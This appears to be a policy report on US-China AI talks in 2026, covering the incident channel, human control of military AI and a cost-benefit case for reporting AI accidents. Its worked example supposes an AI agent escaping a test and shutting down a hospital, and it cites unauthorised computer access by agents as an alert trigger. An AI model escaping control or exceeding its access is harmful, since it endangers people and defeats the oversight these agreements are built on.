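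There is some evidence that the pressure moves from companies to governments, but it is mixed with ordinary disputes about cost and who should regulate. The 99–1 vote also shows that lawmakers do not always act on fear of falling behind. According to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*, Democrats gained control of both chambers of Congress in November 2026. This may make an override harder to pass. Trump has also resisted international rules, telling Asia-Pacific leaders that month that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.

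### What the United States and China agreed

The two governments held their first dialogue on AI in September 2026 during trade talks in the United States, as Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports. Later that month President Xi visited Washington, and the two sides announced a continuing dialogue and a channel for telling each other about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official accounts, which differ mainly in their wording:

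| | White House | Chinese State Council |
|---|---|---|
| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Subject | Risks and benefits of SI | Risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Channel | For SI incidents | For AI incidents |

"Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI in general. The White House said that Trump and Xi had agreed to use the term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). China's foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*. Neither account mentions limits on AI development, verification or penalties.

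The United States and China set their next round of AI talks for 27 November, according to the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the American side, said he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, as quoted in *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Ten days before the planned meeting, neither government had said who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Neither had announced a result by early December, and it is unclear whether the meeting took place.

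Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep a human involved in any major military operation, and that this had "nothing to do with competition", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included the agreement. Biden and Xi affirmed in 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, so the new understanding would be broader if both sides confirmed it.

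Bessent's remark about competition is too optimistic. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that China's military wants AI to help it decide faster than its opponents. Commanders on both sides could come to rely on AI advice if waiting for a person to decide seemed likely to lose a battle.

### Why an incident channel is easier to keep

A state that secretly breaks a limit on training may gain a lasting military or economic lead. The main benefit of not reporting an accident is avoiding embarrassment, and the state risks the other side mistaking the accident for an attack.

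Suppose an American AI agent escapes from a test and shuts down a Chinese hospital. If China wrongly concludes that the United States attacked it and retaliates, each country loses 50. The chance of that mistake is 10 per cent if the United States says nothing and 2 per cent if it warns China. The United States also loses 2 by giving a warning, because it reveals a failure and perhaps something about how the agent works. Its expected loss is therefore 5 if it stays silent and 3 if it warns China. The United States does better by giving the warning even if it doubts that China would do the same.

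The result changes if China has only a one in four chance of tracing the agent. The expected loss from silence is then 1.25, and the United States does better by saying nothing. An incident channel is therefore most useful for accidents that the other side would notice anyway.

After the Chernobyl reactor exploded in 1986, the Soviet government announced nothing for two days, until after Swedish instruments detected the fallout. Within five months, governments negotiated a convention on early notification of nuclear accidents, and the Soviet Union signed it. Radiation crosses borders and is hard to hide, whereas an AI agent may leave traces only in its victim's computer records, where investigators could easily mistake its work for a human hacker's.

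A government also cannot report an incident it doesn't know about. Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told VOA (*US, China plan AI incident channel*) that each country would first have to require its own companies to report serious incidents. The two governments would then need a common threshold for alerts. He suggested that one trigger could be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to computers in either country. The Commission's experience suggests that the first step is difficult even with a law already in force.

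Governments may also refuse to talk even when talking requires little of them. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. The AI dialogue may be vulnerable to similar disputes because it began within the trade talks, and the tariff truce runs only until 10 January 2027.

### Whether the talks can lead to more

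Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks September's modest results may be close to the most the relationship allows. At a panel covered by VOA, he said the United States is ahead in AI but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. That gives both governments a reason to keep racing. Trump said the two countries could establish safeguards together, but also said "Whoever wins SI wins", according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026).

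Events since September have also made talks harder. The United States tightened its chip controls three days before the Shenzhen meeting. Guo Shan, an economist at Hutong Research, told CNA that a scandal over Nvidia chips allegedly diverted to China had probably reduced the chance of talks on AI safety. She added that Beijing could see Trump's officials fighting over chip policy and did not know whom to approach.

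On a more hopeful view, small agreements build confidence for larger ones. McGuire himself accepts that dialogue could help both governments understand the risks and build some trust. Officials who have handled several alerts together would know whom to call and how much to believe them. Yeni Şafak's *China hails US AI dialogue as pathway for global governance* reports that Bessent has raised the possibility of joint protocols for uncontrollable agents and for keeping cyber and biological weapons capabilities away from non-state groups. Both governments would gain from denying such weapons to terrorists, regardless of which government was ahead in AI.

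Confidence in each other helps most if the two countries are in a trust dilemma, because in a prisoner's dilemma they would still be tempted to race even if their alerts were accurate. Maintaining an incident channel is easy, so it is weak evidence of whether a government would respect a limit on its most capable models. Reporting an accident that the other side could never have discovered would be better evidence of good faith, because the government could have stayed silent at no risk.
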